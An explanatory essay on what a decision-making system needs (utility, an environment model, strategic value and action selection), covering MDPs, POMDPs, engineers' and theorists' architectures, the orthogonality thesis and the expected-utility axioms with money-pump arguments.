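# What a decision-making system needs: utility, a model of the environment, strategic evaluation and action selection

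## What does it mean to decide under dynamic uncertainty?

Decision-making under dynamic uncertainty means acting repeatedly in a world that changes, partly because of one's own actions, in ways that one can predict only with probabilities. Russell and Norvig use taxi driving as their hard case in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. Each turn affects which streets come next, other cars keep moving while the driver thinks, and a tyre occasionally blows out. A crossword is much easier in this respect because the grid changes only when somebody writes in it. Control engineers, economists, brain scientists and AI researchers all work on the problem, and much of their work uses one mathematical description of it that dates from the 1950s.

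Some engineers and brain theorists make a strong claim about what the problem demands. They argue that any intelligent system that acts in such a world must contain four things:

1. a built-in measure of how good a situation is in itself (utility);
2. a model of the environment, for predicting what is likely to follow from an action;
3. a strategic evaluation, which turns the built-in measure into an estimate of how good a situation is in the long run;
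4. a means of selecting actions.

Similar lists appear in engineering without the "must". In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) lists the basic functions as perceiving the environment, assessing the situation, deciding on actions and executing them. Perceiving includes updating a world model, and assessing includes working out the value of the situation. Molina is describing what engineers commonly build. The claim that nobody could build an intelligent system any other way is much stronger, and whether it is true depends a good deal on what "contain" means.

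### A forager with three places to go

We can define the terms with a small example. A forager spends each day in one of three places. The meadow has a little food, the ridge has none and the orchard has a lot. At the end of each day, the forager picks its next move from those available there.

| Place today | Utility (U) | Action | Place tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 1 | Stay | Meadow |
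| Meadow | 1 | Climb | Ridge |
| Ridge | 0 | Return | Meadow |
| Ridge | 0 | Go on | Orchard with probability 0.5, otherwise meadow |
| Orchard | 10 | Go back (no choice) | Meadow |

The forager's situation on a given day is a *state*, and the things it can do there are *actions*. A *transition probability* is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. For example, if the forager goes on from the ridge, the transition probability for the orchard is 0.5. *Intrinsic utility*, or U, is a score for how good a state is in itself. States, actions, transition probabilities and scores together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP with the same four parts, except that the score can depend on the action as well as the state.

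A decision process is "Markov" if the next state and score depend only on the present state and action, so knowing more about the past would not improve the prediction. Sutton and Barto point out in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that this restricts what counts as a state. If the orchard took a week to grow new fruit, "in the orchard" would no longer be a full description, and the state would also have to include the number of days since the last visit.

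Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score at each step, called the *reward*. Sutton and Barto count the calculation of reward as part of the environment, even where it physically happens inside an animal's body or a robot's casing. They do this because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Russell and Norvig share this worry, and insist on judging an agent by the state of its environment because an agent that graded itself could reach perfection by deluding itself.

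A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The forager has a choice in only two places, with two options in each. If it always does the same thing in the same place, it has four possible policies.

### Good today and good in the long run

Suppose the forager always heads for the next state with the highest U. In the meadow, staying yields 1 tomorrow and climbing yields 0, so it stays, and it makes the same choice every day after that. On the ridge, the same rule would send it onward, because returning yields 1 and going on yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 on average, but a forager that starts in the meadow never reaches the ridge. One that starts anywhere else is back in the meadow within two days and stays there.

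The forager is right about U, since the ridge has no food, but U leaves out where the ridge can lead. Barto, Sutton and Watkins make the general point in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that a decision with a high immediate payoff may prevent a high payoff later, so it doesn't necessarily belong in the best policy.

*Strategic value*, or V, is the quantity that takes the later payoffs into account. It is the expected total of present and future utility from a state, given the policy that the system will follow:

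V(s) = expected value of U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

Here s₀ is today's state, s₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks utility for each step of delay. The forager's γ is 0.9, so a day in the orchard counts for 10 today, 9 tomorrow and 8.1 the day after. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the days have no end. Kaelbling and colleagues also mention that the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total for an agent whose run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. For the forager, that would be a one-in-ten chance of being eaten each day.

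One could instead fix a number of days and add up the utility without discounting. But few systems know their last day in advance, and even for those that do, the best action would depend on the date. With one day left to come, climbing to the ridge is pointless whatever the orchard holds. If the future is endless and discounted, the forager always has the same expected time ahead of it, and some policy that does not depend on the date is best from every starting state.

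V depends on the policy as well as the place. The ridge has a higher value for a forager that will go on from it than for one that always turns back. It isn't obvious from the table whether the climb is worthwhile with these numbers. The usual way to find out is to use the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

U and V are easy to confuse, because people use words like "good" and "valuable" for both. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. Capturing a piece is usually a good sign, which V should reflect, but if the designer writes it into the reward (U), the program may learn to collect pieces while losing games. The engineer Paul Werbos makes the same distinction for brains in *Values, Goals and Utility in an Engineering-Based Theory of Mammalian Intelligence*. In his account, a largely inborn motivational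 system supplies U in response to things like blood sugar and pain, while the animal learns its strategic assessment of situations (which he writes J) from experience. Pugh (1976), in *Human Values, Free Will, and the Conscious Mind*, similarly distinguishes primary values, which a designer or evolution builds in, from secondary values, which the system develops for itself to help solve problems.

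### When part of the state is hidden

The forager always knows where it is, but most real systems don't. Kaelbling and colleagues begin with a robot navigating an office building with unreliable wheels and sensors. It sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. If the robot chooses its action using only its latest sensor reading, it will do the same thing at every spot that looks the same. Adding some randomness helps a bit because it can break the robot out of loops. To do really well, the robot has to use its memory of past actions and observations.

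The formal version is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the MDP with a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation given the last action and the resulting state. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into two parts. A state estimator maintains a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. The policy then chooses actions based on the belief state, because the agent cannot observe the true state directly.

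In one worked example, an agent moves along a row of four squares. The goal is on the third square, and the other three look identical. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, but the agent stays put if the move would take it off the end of the row. The agent starts by giving squares 1, 2 and 4 a probability of one third each, then tries to move east. This puts a third of the total probability on the goal square, nearly all of it from square 2. But the agent doesn't see the goal, so it rules out that square and scales up the other probabilities until they sum to 1, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt to move east, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent can now be almost three-quarters sure that it is on the last square, even though both observations were the same.

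Written out, the update for each possible new state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

where b is the old belief, b′ the new one, T the transition probability and O the probability of making observation o after action a has led to s′. The sum predicts where the action has probably taken the agent, and O corrects the prediction in the light of what the agent then saw. If the agent does this properly, the belief state holds everything in its history that bears on the present state, and it can forget the rest.

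An agent usually needs to track the probability of each possible state so that it can tell when it is lost. If it assigns a probability of 0.45 to each of two squares, for example, it has reason to read a sign or ask the way. Doing so takes time and is worthwhile only when the agent is unsure. Keeping only the most probable state is simpler, and in some cases it is good enough.

A system doesn't need to estimate the hidden part of the world when that part has no bearing on its choice. Russell and Norvig note that even an agent with no sensors can sometimes reach its goals with certainty. When a system does need an estimate, it doesn't have to be a list of probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the solution to a POMDP can sometimes be expressed as a small controller with finite memory, which moves from one memory state to another as observations come in. Such a controller tracks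 what matters about the hidden state without storing explicit probabilities.

### What "must contain" could mean

The same difficulty affects all four parts. For example, the claim that a system must contain a utility function could mean one of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The claim that a system has a utility function could mean three things. It could be an *as-if description*, which says only that the system behaves as if it had one, and which we can test by watching its behaviour. It could be a claim about *required information*, which says that no system will do well at the task unless the information a utility function carries somehow gets into its behaviour. A mathematical proof could support this, as could a fair comparison between systems that have the information and systems that lack it. Or it could mean that the system has a *distinct mechanism*, an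 identifiable component that does the job of a utility function and that an investigator could find and alter to see the effects. People usually picture a distinct mechanism when they see a diagram with four boxes.

A simple mechanical thermostat shows that a system can behave as if it maximises a utility without evaluating one. When the room falls below 20 °C, a bending metal strip closes a switch and the heater comes on. Describing the thermostat as maximising a utility that peaks at 20 °C predicts its behaviour quite well, but so do many other descriptions. The utility could fall off in proportion to the distance from 20 °C, or to the square of the distance, and the switch would close at the same moments. Nothing inside the thermostat makes one of these descriptions correct, because no part of it scores anything.

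Some of the information is still built into the thermostat. The position of a screw sets the target temperature, and the wiring assumes that the machine it controls heats the room. If the same switch were connected to an air conditioner, it would make a cold room colder. The thermostat cannot detect this error, so whoever installs it has to know which machine it controls. Nothing in the device represents long-run value, and in an ordinary room it hardly needs to, because the switch has little to act on besides the present temperature.

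As-if descriptions are easy to produce, and *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* gives an extreme example. Werbos notes there that classical physics can describe the whole universe as choosing its history to maximise the total of a certain quantity across space and time, though physicists have argued over whether "maximise" is the right word. Werbos takes this as encouragement to treat the brain as an optimiser too. It is also a reason for caution, because if the description fits a falling stone, fitting it to a brain doesn't show that the brain has a part the stone lacks.

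The lookup table is the harder case because it can do its task as well as anything could. Russell and Norvig distinguish the *agent function*, which lists what an agent would do after every possible history of perceptions, from the *agent program*, which produces that behaviour. One possible program stores the list and looks up the answer. The forager could run on a table with two rows, one for the meadow and one for the ridge. Whatever the best policy is, some table matches it exactly, and an observer could never tell a forager using that table from one that weighs up its prospects every evening, even though the table doesn't contain the 10, the 0.5 or the 0.9.

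Those numbers still mattered when a person, or some process of trial and error, filled in the table's rows. If a frost kills the orchard, the right entries may change, but the table will still give the old ones. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle with the same limitation. It fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the way back, it still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The routine evolved to rely on something that is usually true in the beetle's world, and the beetle cannot revise it.

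Outside toy problems, tables also become too large to store. Russell and Norvig calculate that a table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. For an hour of taxi driving with a single camera, the number of entries would be about 250 billion digits long. A competent driver must therefore be far more compact than a table, which gives a designer good reason to have it store facts about the world and work out actions from them.

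A compact program need not have all four parts. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The score used to judge the program is not part of it. If the score is one point per clean square per time step, they claim that no other agent can expect to do better. If there is also a penalty of one point per move, the same program does badly because it keeps moving back and forth between two clean squares forever.

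## Who has argued that a decision-making system needs these four parts?

The two-square vacuum cleaner needs only a rule for choosing actions, so anyone who says that an intelligent system must have all four parts has to explain why. Most of the people who have done so were designing planning or control systems for much harder problems than cleaning a floor. Their reasons and their lists of required parts differ.

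### The same loop in planners, robots and neural networks

In the 1970s Pugh was principal scientist at General Research Corporation, an American company, and wrote about computer systems that plan investments, production schedules and hypothetical wars. He calls their common design a *value-driven decision system*. It always has at least five components, he says:

1. an input system for data;
2. a processing system that uses the data to update a "mental model" of the problem;
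3. a procedure for searching through the possible decisions;
4. a simulation, which uses the model to project what each decision would probably lead to;
5. an algorithm that puts a value on each projected outcome.

Pugh thinks this design is unavoidable because engineers kept ending up with it. He reports that as planning problems became more complex, other designs became less feasible and the practical ones began to converge on this one. He thinks evolution probably met similar difficulties, so the brains of the more advanced species converged on it too.

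Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, describes a very similar loop in robots. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Albus worked, had spent thirteen years putting versions of one control architecture into laboratory robots, factory machinery and undersea vehicles. In his account, a *behaviour generation* element produces plans, a *world model* predicts their results and a *value judgment* element evaluates those results. Behaviour generation then carries out the highest-rated plan. *Sensory processing* keeps the world model up to date.

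Albus presents it as a theorem that intelligence has these four elements. He uses "theorem" loosely, for statements that he feels existing logic or evidence could show to be true, and he admits that few of his theorems are proven. He argues informally for value judgment, saying that an animal without it would soon be eaten and a machine without it would soon disable itself by doing something inappropriate.

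The theorem is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Albus wants a definition of intelligence that covers everything from a thermostat to Einstein. He writes that intelligence requires, at a minimum, sensing, deciding and controlling action, and that representing knowledge in a world model belongs to the higher levels. But no part of a simple thermostat evaluates anything, so either it has no intelligence or intelligence doesn't always need the four elements. The theorem is more plausible if it applies only to systems that plan.

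LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes the loop again, this time for a system made of neural networks. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. When his agent plans, it goes through these steps:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
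4. A cost module adds up how bad those states would be.
5. The actor revises the sequence to bring the cost down, repeating the prediction and scoring as often as necessary.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from what it now perceives.

The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate discomfort, such as pain or hunger, and does not learn. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost. These two parts are U and V with the sign reversed, because the agent tries to keep cost low.

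LeCun argues that an agent with a world model needs fewer trials to learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas a self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement-learning trials to learn not to take a bend too fast. An agent with a world model can simulate most of those accidents instead of having them. LeCun also argues for giving the agent an intrinsic cost, because an engineer can write down an objective more easily than a complete set of behaviours, and an agent that pursues an objective can adapt when conditions change.

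These are good reasons to build the parts, but they don't show that the parts are necessary. LeCun's own agent can also act through a policy module, which picks an action directly from the estimated state without using the world model or the cost. The agent can work out a task by planning and then train the policy module to imitate the result. It then acts much like a forager with a two-row table, except that it can return to planning when conditions change, such as when a frost kills the orchard.

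Engineers working decades apart on schedules, robots and neural networks describe the same loop, but all of them set out to build planners. A system that compares plans before acting has to come up with plans, predict where they lead and score the results, almost by definition. So the engineers' agreement is good evidence about what planners need, but very little evidence about whether a system that doesn't plan could do the same job.

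The cases are also less independent than they look. LeCun says that other authors had already formulated almost all of his ideas, and he identifies his planning loop as *model-predictive control*, a standard method in engineering. Pugh is reporting designers' experience. A rival design that failed in the 1970s could have failed because of the design itself, the computers of the day or the limits of what designers knew how to do. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to make serious attempts to build systems without the parts, on tasks where those systems had a fair chance of succeeding.

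### Reading the parts off an equation

Werbos reached his version after trying and failing in the 1960s to make a simpler idea work. The psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested that intelligence might emerge from a huge number of neurons that all follow one learning rule. Hebb's rule in effect calculates correlations, which is enough for an associative memory, but Werbos concluded that it wasn't enough for good prediction or control. In 1967 he went back to the mathematics and decided to build systems that learn to approximate the Bellman equation. He published the idea in 1968.

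By 1972 Werbos had a design with three types of neuron and three learning rules instead of one. The *Critic* network estimates strategic value. The *Model* network predicts changes in the environment and also estimates its present state, which takes more than the latest sensory input. The *Action* network chooses what to do. The utility comes instead from a largely inborn motivational system, which Werbos calls the Primary Motivational System and places outside "the intelligence proper".

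The Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to its utility plus the discounted expected value of the best next step. Using it to choose an action requires the utility, the probabilities of the next states, the values of those states and a way to find the best action. Werbos's four parts provide these. Of the arguments for the four parts, this one best explains why each is on the list.

According to Werbos, using the Bellman equation is the only exact and efficient way to compute an optimal strategy for a general problem of this kind. Even if that is right, it doesn't tell us much about brains, because he doesn't think that brains find optimal strategies. He thinks they learn approximately optimal ones with limited resources, and that neither brains nor computers will ever play perfect chess. A system that only needs an approximation might get close enough without using the Bellman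 equation.

Even an exactly optimal system need not have the four parts, as the forager's table shows. The derivation supports the claim that certain information is required, but it does not show that the finished system has a separate mechanism for each term of the equation.

Werbos's own claim is also narrower than "any intelligent system". He allows that the simplest animals may be born with fixed rules for what to do in each state, but he thinks more advanced animals select actions by their likely results.

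Werbos sets four tests for models of brain-like intelligence. The model must work in engineering applications as a completely learning-based system. It must have an "emotional" or "values" component, so that it can learn to pursue goals over time. It must have an "expectations" component, which he thinks necessary to explain experiments on classical conditioning, where an animal learns that one event predicts another. It must also be able to take physical actions, such as controlling motors or muscles. He says that only one class of neural network model had passed all four tests as of 1995.

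Werbos calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. They don't help show that the parts themselves are necessary, because two of them only check whether a model has a certain component. But a model with every component could still fail the engineering test by not working. A model can also have the right parts, pass all four tests and still be a poor model of mammalian intelligence. By 1997 Werbos regarded the models that had passed as essentially obsolete in that respect.

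### Agreement between five disciplines

Sutton (2022), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, makes a more modest case in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*. He looks for a model of the decision-maker that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share, and leaves out anything specific to one organism, world or application.

Sutton lists four internal components. Perception infers the present state from the agent's observations, a reactive policy maps that state to an action, a value function estimates long-run worth, and a transition model predicts what would follow from an action. He argues that the disciplines use different names for essentially the same ideas and would benefit from neutral terms. He describes the agreement among them as widespread but not universal. In his abstract, he uses "must" only for input, output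 and a goal, so he isn't claiming there that every agent needs all four components.

The five disciplines have long borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this picture than it would be if they had reached it separately. Werbos says that his picture owes a lot to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose work on utility is famous in economics, and that they in turn put ideas from Mill and Bentham into mathematics. He points out elsewhere that the same notion of utility underlies decision theory, investment analysis and dynamic programming. When a neuroscientist and a control engineer both talk about value functions, one of them may have got the idea from the other's field.

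Researchers can drop a borrowed idea that turns out to be useless, so the agreement is decent evidence that the four components are a helpful way to describe decision-makers in several fields. It is weaker evidence that the components exist as separate mechanisms, and weaker still that an agent needs them. Keeping only what the disciplines share might also leave out something that an agent badly needs but economists never had a reason to discuss.

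### The lists side by side

| | Utility | Environment model | Strategic evaluation | Action selection | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugh | Primary values, in the value algorithm | Mental model and simulation | Secondary values (not among the five components) | Search through decisions | Data input |
| Werbos | U, from the Primary Motivational System | Model network | J, from the Critic network | Action network | Fixed processing of inputs and outputs |
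| Albus | Value judgment | World model | Value judgment | Behaviour generation | Sensory processing |
| Sutton | Reward, formally in the world | Transition model | Value function | Reactive policy | Perception |
| LeCun | Intrinsic cost | World model | Critic | Actor | Perception, short-term memory, configurator |

Werbos and LeCun come closest to dividing a decision-making system into utility, a model, strategic evaluation and action selection. Albus and Sutton each list four parts, but their lists differ from each other and from this one.

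The lists agree most on including an environment model and something that selects actions, and much less on how to treat value. Albus has a single element that evaluates both the present situation and the predicted results of plans, without separating what is good in itself from what is good in the long run. Pugh separates primary from secondary values, but says only that a system may develop secondary ones. His secondary values are also broader than V, since they include people's moral and social principles, which people need not arrive at by adding up expected utility.

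### Perception, search, memory and learning

Albus, Sutton and LeCun all list perception as a part, while Werbos assigns much of that job to his Model network. Perception is hard to separate from modelling. The agent in the row of four squares needed the transition probabilities to work out where it was. Albus's sensory processing likewise compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions, and LeCun's world model fills in what perception has missed. If the hidden part of the state matters, the system has to keep track of it, but whether a separate component does this is mostly a choice about how to divide up the system.

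Search makes more difference. Pugh describes a production scheduler that its users moved to another computer, which stored numbers with slightly different accuracy. The basic design was the same, but the new machine could not reproduce the old schedules. The two machines' schedules might match for the first few weeks, but eventually two options would be almost equal, and the tiny difference in rounding would change which one was chosen. After that, the machines were solving different problems, and their schedules soon had little in common. Pugh adds that the order in which a system examines its options can have the same effect. So knowing a system's values and its model of the world may not be enough to predict what it will do.

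Sutton's reactive policy doesn't have to search when it acts, whereas LeCun's actor can either search or react. LeCun leaves the search method open. If small changes in an action produce small changes in cost, the actor can use gradient descent, but a choice between turning left and turning right may need another method, such as tree search.

Search also soon requires a lot of computation, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Albus stacks planners in levels so that each needs to look only about ten steps ahead. The steps become shorter and more detailed from the top level to the bottom, and his seven levels span timescales from a day to three milliseconds. Every node has its own sensory processing, world model, value judgment and behaviour generation, so the complete system has many copies of each of the four elements. LeCun instead supposes that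 humans and animals have a single world-model "engine", which they reconfigure for each task. He suggests that this might be why people can concentrate on only one complex task at a time.

LeCun's plan has a separate memory module that stores states together with their costs, and the critic learns from these records. Albus instead puts stored knowledge in the world model's database. Pugh lists nine functions of the human decision system, including memory and what he calls the allocation of intellectual effort.

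LeCun's *configurator* has much the same job as this last function. It sets up the other modules for the task at hand and chooses subgoals. He calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview published four months before the paper, also lists how to build and train the configurator among the problems still to be solved. The four-part list has no entry for deciding what to think about, though every system needs some way to do this, whether a fixed rule or a cleverer method, because no system can think about everything at once.

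Albus and Werbos disagree more directly about learning. Albus holds that a system can be intelligent without learning, and needs to learn only to become more intelligent through experience. Many creatures, he says, act intelligently by instinct. Werbos says that intelligence is about learning to make better choices. To a large extent they are defining intelligence differently, but the definition affects how strong the case for the four parts is. If a system never learns, a designer or evolution can do all the evaluating in advance and give it a table of what to do in each situation. A system that improves through trial and error needs some signal of which changes were improvements, though that signal can come from outside the system.

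### Is utility inside the agent?

Sutton formally places reward in the world, whereas LeCun puts the intrinsic cost inside the agent and considers this an important difference from reinforcement learning. He says that in most reinforcement learning the environment serves as the intrinsic cost, so the agent doesn't know the function that scores it. It has to act, see what reward it gets and learn over many trials how to do better. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain that an agent that knows the function can instead predict the future cost of an action without taking it. Werbos likewise distinguishes his approach from ordinary reinforcement learning partly by letting the controller know its utility function.

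If the forager knows the rule that plenty of food is worth 10, it can score an orchard it has only imagined. If it merely receives a 10 on arrival, it first has to visit some orchards and learn which kinds give high rewards. It can then use what it has learned in place of the rule. An agent whose reward comes from outside can therefore still plan, but it has more to learn and may learn it wrongly.

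Some of the remaining disagreement is only about where to draw the line between the agent and its environment. Werbos places his Primary Motivational System inside the brain but outside the intelligence itself. Sutton and Barto's convention about reward would place the same system in the environment, though both descriptions fit the same animal.

The same quantity can reflect strategic value in one part of a brain and serve as utility in another. In 1987 Werbos proposed a second design with an upper and a lower learning system, in which the moment-to-moment change in the upper system's J (strategic value) supplies much of the lower system's U (utility).

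Albus puts value judgment inside the system but says that the system's ultimate goal and the standard of success come from outside. For a machine, designers, programmers and operators usually set them. For an animal, he says the ultimate goal is to spread its genes, and natural selection determines what counts as success. This distinction matters more than the one about boundaries, because the inner score and the outer standard can differ. An animal may eat something because it tastes sweet, without considering whether that will help it reproduce. Similarly, a machine could score every situation exactly as its value judgment element prescribes and still fail by its designer's standard.

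However they draw the boundary, these authors mostly want to keep basic utility out of the learning system's control. LeCun is the most explicit, saying that the intrinsic cost must be immune to learning and to outside modification, or the agent's behaviour may collapse or drift in a bad direction. But he weakens this protection by letting the configurator change the weights on the intrinsic cost's terms. Suppose one option scores 4 for hunger and 1 for pain, and another scores 1 for hunger and 6 for pain. With equal weights, the costs are 5 and 7, so the agent picks the less painful option. If the configurator cuts the weight on pain to a quarter, the costs become 4.25 and 2.5, and the agent picks the more painful one. Neither term has changed, but in practice the agent now has a different utility function. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make an agent's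 basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails.

Pugh goes further and argues that no system could supply its own basic values. A system choosing its values would need some standard to choose by, or the choice would be random. That standard would then be the more basic value. So the chain of standards has to start with something the system did not choose. The argument seems right, but a numerical utility is not the only possible starting point. A fixed rule like the vacuum cleaner's would work just as well.

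## Why would a decision-maker need a built-in utility function?

Pugh's chain of standards is one version of the *regress argument*, an old argument about means and ends. The forager climbs to the ridge because the ridge leads to the orchard. It goes to the orchard for food, and it wants food to stay alive. Each reason justifies a means by an end. Like Pugh's standards, these reasons have to end with something the forager pursues for its own sake.

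Knowing more facts won't give a decision-maker its ultimate goal. With a perfect model, the forager could predict its chance of reaching the orchard, how much fruit is there and what the fruit will do to its body. A second forager with the same model could be trying to starve, and it would make different moves even though the two agreed on every prediction. David Hume made much the same point in the eighteenth century, when he argued that reasoning can find the means to an end but can't supply the end. Pugh calls such an end a primary value, and it usually comes from a designer or from evolution.

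Werbos puts utility at the foundation of the whole system. He says that what people call goals or intentions are usually subgoals, which they adopt because they expect better results, and the utility function defines "better". He traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that all human effort ultimately aims at happiness.

The regress argument works, but it proves less than the phrase "built-in utility function" suggests. The chain could stop at several final goals that can't be compared on a common scale, so the argument gives no reason to expect a single number. The final goal can also lie outside the system, as it does for the thermostat, where only the householder cares about being warm. A system can also acquire a final goal later. Somebody who takes up running for their health may come to love it and keep running when a doctor advises against it. They weren't born with this new goal, and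 they didn't deduce it from any fact about running.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

If prediction and planning don't determine what an agent ultimately pursues, getting better at them shouldn't determine it either. This is the main idea behind the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's score, the program will search for ways to lose as thoroughly as it searched for ways to win.

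The main reply, from philosophers who think there are moral facts, is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these facts and then want to act on them, so facts could supply an end after all. This requires that moral facts exist and that knowing them would motivate any agent. The second requirement is harder to believe. People often do things they sincerely think are wrong, and a program could answer every ethical question correctly even if its answers had no connection to the score that drives its actions. A defender could say that such a program doesn't really understand ethics. But if understanding includes being motivated, the thesis still holds for prediction and planning, which are the abilities that make an agent effective.

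A more modest reply is that goals and intelligence aren't completely independent. An agent can't pursue a goal that it can't represent, so a thermostat can't aim at world peace. The process that makes a system more capable may also change its goals. These points limit what we can infer from the thesis about the agents that people or evolution will produce. They don't refute it, because it is only about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible.

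### How gambles put numbers on preferences

The separate case for a numerical utility starts from how an agent ranks gambles. Werbos gives the example that most people prefer steak to hamburger and hamburger to nothing. Before John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, he says, most economists thought preferences could only be ranked, so it seemed meaningless to say that the gap between hamburger and nothing was bigger than the gap between steak and hamburger.

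Gambles make it meaningful to compare gaps in utility. Many people prefer a hamburger for certain to a coin flip between steak and nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of steak at 1, the coin flip is worth 0.5, so for these people the hamburger is worth more than 0.5. We can find its exact utility by raising the chance of steak until the person no longer cares which option they get. If that happens at 70%, the hamburger's utility is 0.7. The gap between nothing and the hamburger is then 0.7, while the gap between the hamburger and steak is only 0.3.

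Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when this procedure gives a consistent scale. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four conditions, or axioms, for an agent that ranks gambles A, B and C:

1. Completeness: the agent ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. If both are true, it is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
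3. Independence: it ranks A at least as high as B exactly when it ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, there is some p at which it is indifferent between B and "A with probability p, otherwise C".

The *von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility:

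u(gamble) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where the gamble gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but everything else about the scale is fixed.

The food example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Continuity guarantees a break-even point for hamburger, such as 70%. Independence then lets us swap a hamburger in any gamble for a 70% chance of steak. A gamble with a 50% chance of hamburger, a 20% chance of steak and a 30% chance of nothing is therefore equivalent, for the agent, to a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 55% chance of steak. We can reduce every gamble to some chance of steak in this way, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

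### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't tell us why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual answer is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms this way in the book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Take a diner who prefers steak to hamburger, hamburger to fish and fish to steak, and who starts with a steak:

1. A waiter offers fish for the steak. The diner prefers fish and accepts.
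2. The waiter offers hamburger for the fish. The diner prefers hamburger and accepts.
3. The waiter offers the original steak for the hamburger plus ten cents. The diner prefers steak by more than ten cents' worth and pays.

The diner now has the same steak and ten cents less, and the waiter can start again. This is a *money pump*.

Some money pumps exploit even agents that look ahead, so the diner can't always escape by foreseeing the trades and refusing the first one. Suppose the waiter announces the whole sequence in advance. The diner can pay ten cents for steak now, or wait. If they wait, they can have hamburger, or wait again. If they wait again, they choose between fish and steak, both free. The diner reasons backwards. At the last choice they would take fish, so the middle choice is between hamburger and fish, and they would take hamburger. The first choice is therefore between hamburger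 and steak for ten cents, and they pay for the steak. They could have had it for free by waiting twice and then choosing it.

Reasoning backwards like this normally assumes that the agent would choose sensibly even at points it could only reach by doing something foolish. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that this assumption isn't needed when the recommended move always ends the sequence, as it does here. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, also avoid the assumption in an argument about unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, whichever colour wins. Elga and Gustafsson argue that, under general conditions, agents with this kind of preference will give up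 something they could have kept for free and gain nothing in return.

Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and makes a weaker claim for continuity. Some economists doubt that money pumps can justify all these conditions. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, show that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. The argument also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the diner enjoys swapping plates, the swaps may have been worth the ten cents, and their preferences over whole evenings could be consistent.

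### Can an agent leave some options unranked?

Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the common claim that mathematicians have proved that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a *dominated strategy*. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem, also often cited, does concern them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

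Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a *preferential gap*. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them if we add a dollar to it. But somebody choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. An agent with gaps like this violates completeness, and no single utility function can represent its preferences. Having to pick one option doesn't show that the agent prefers it, because the agent could pick arbitrarily.

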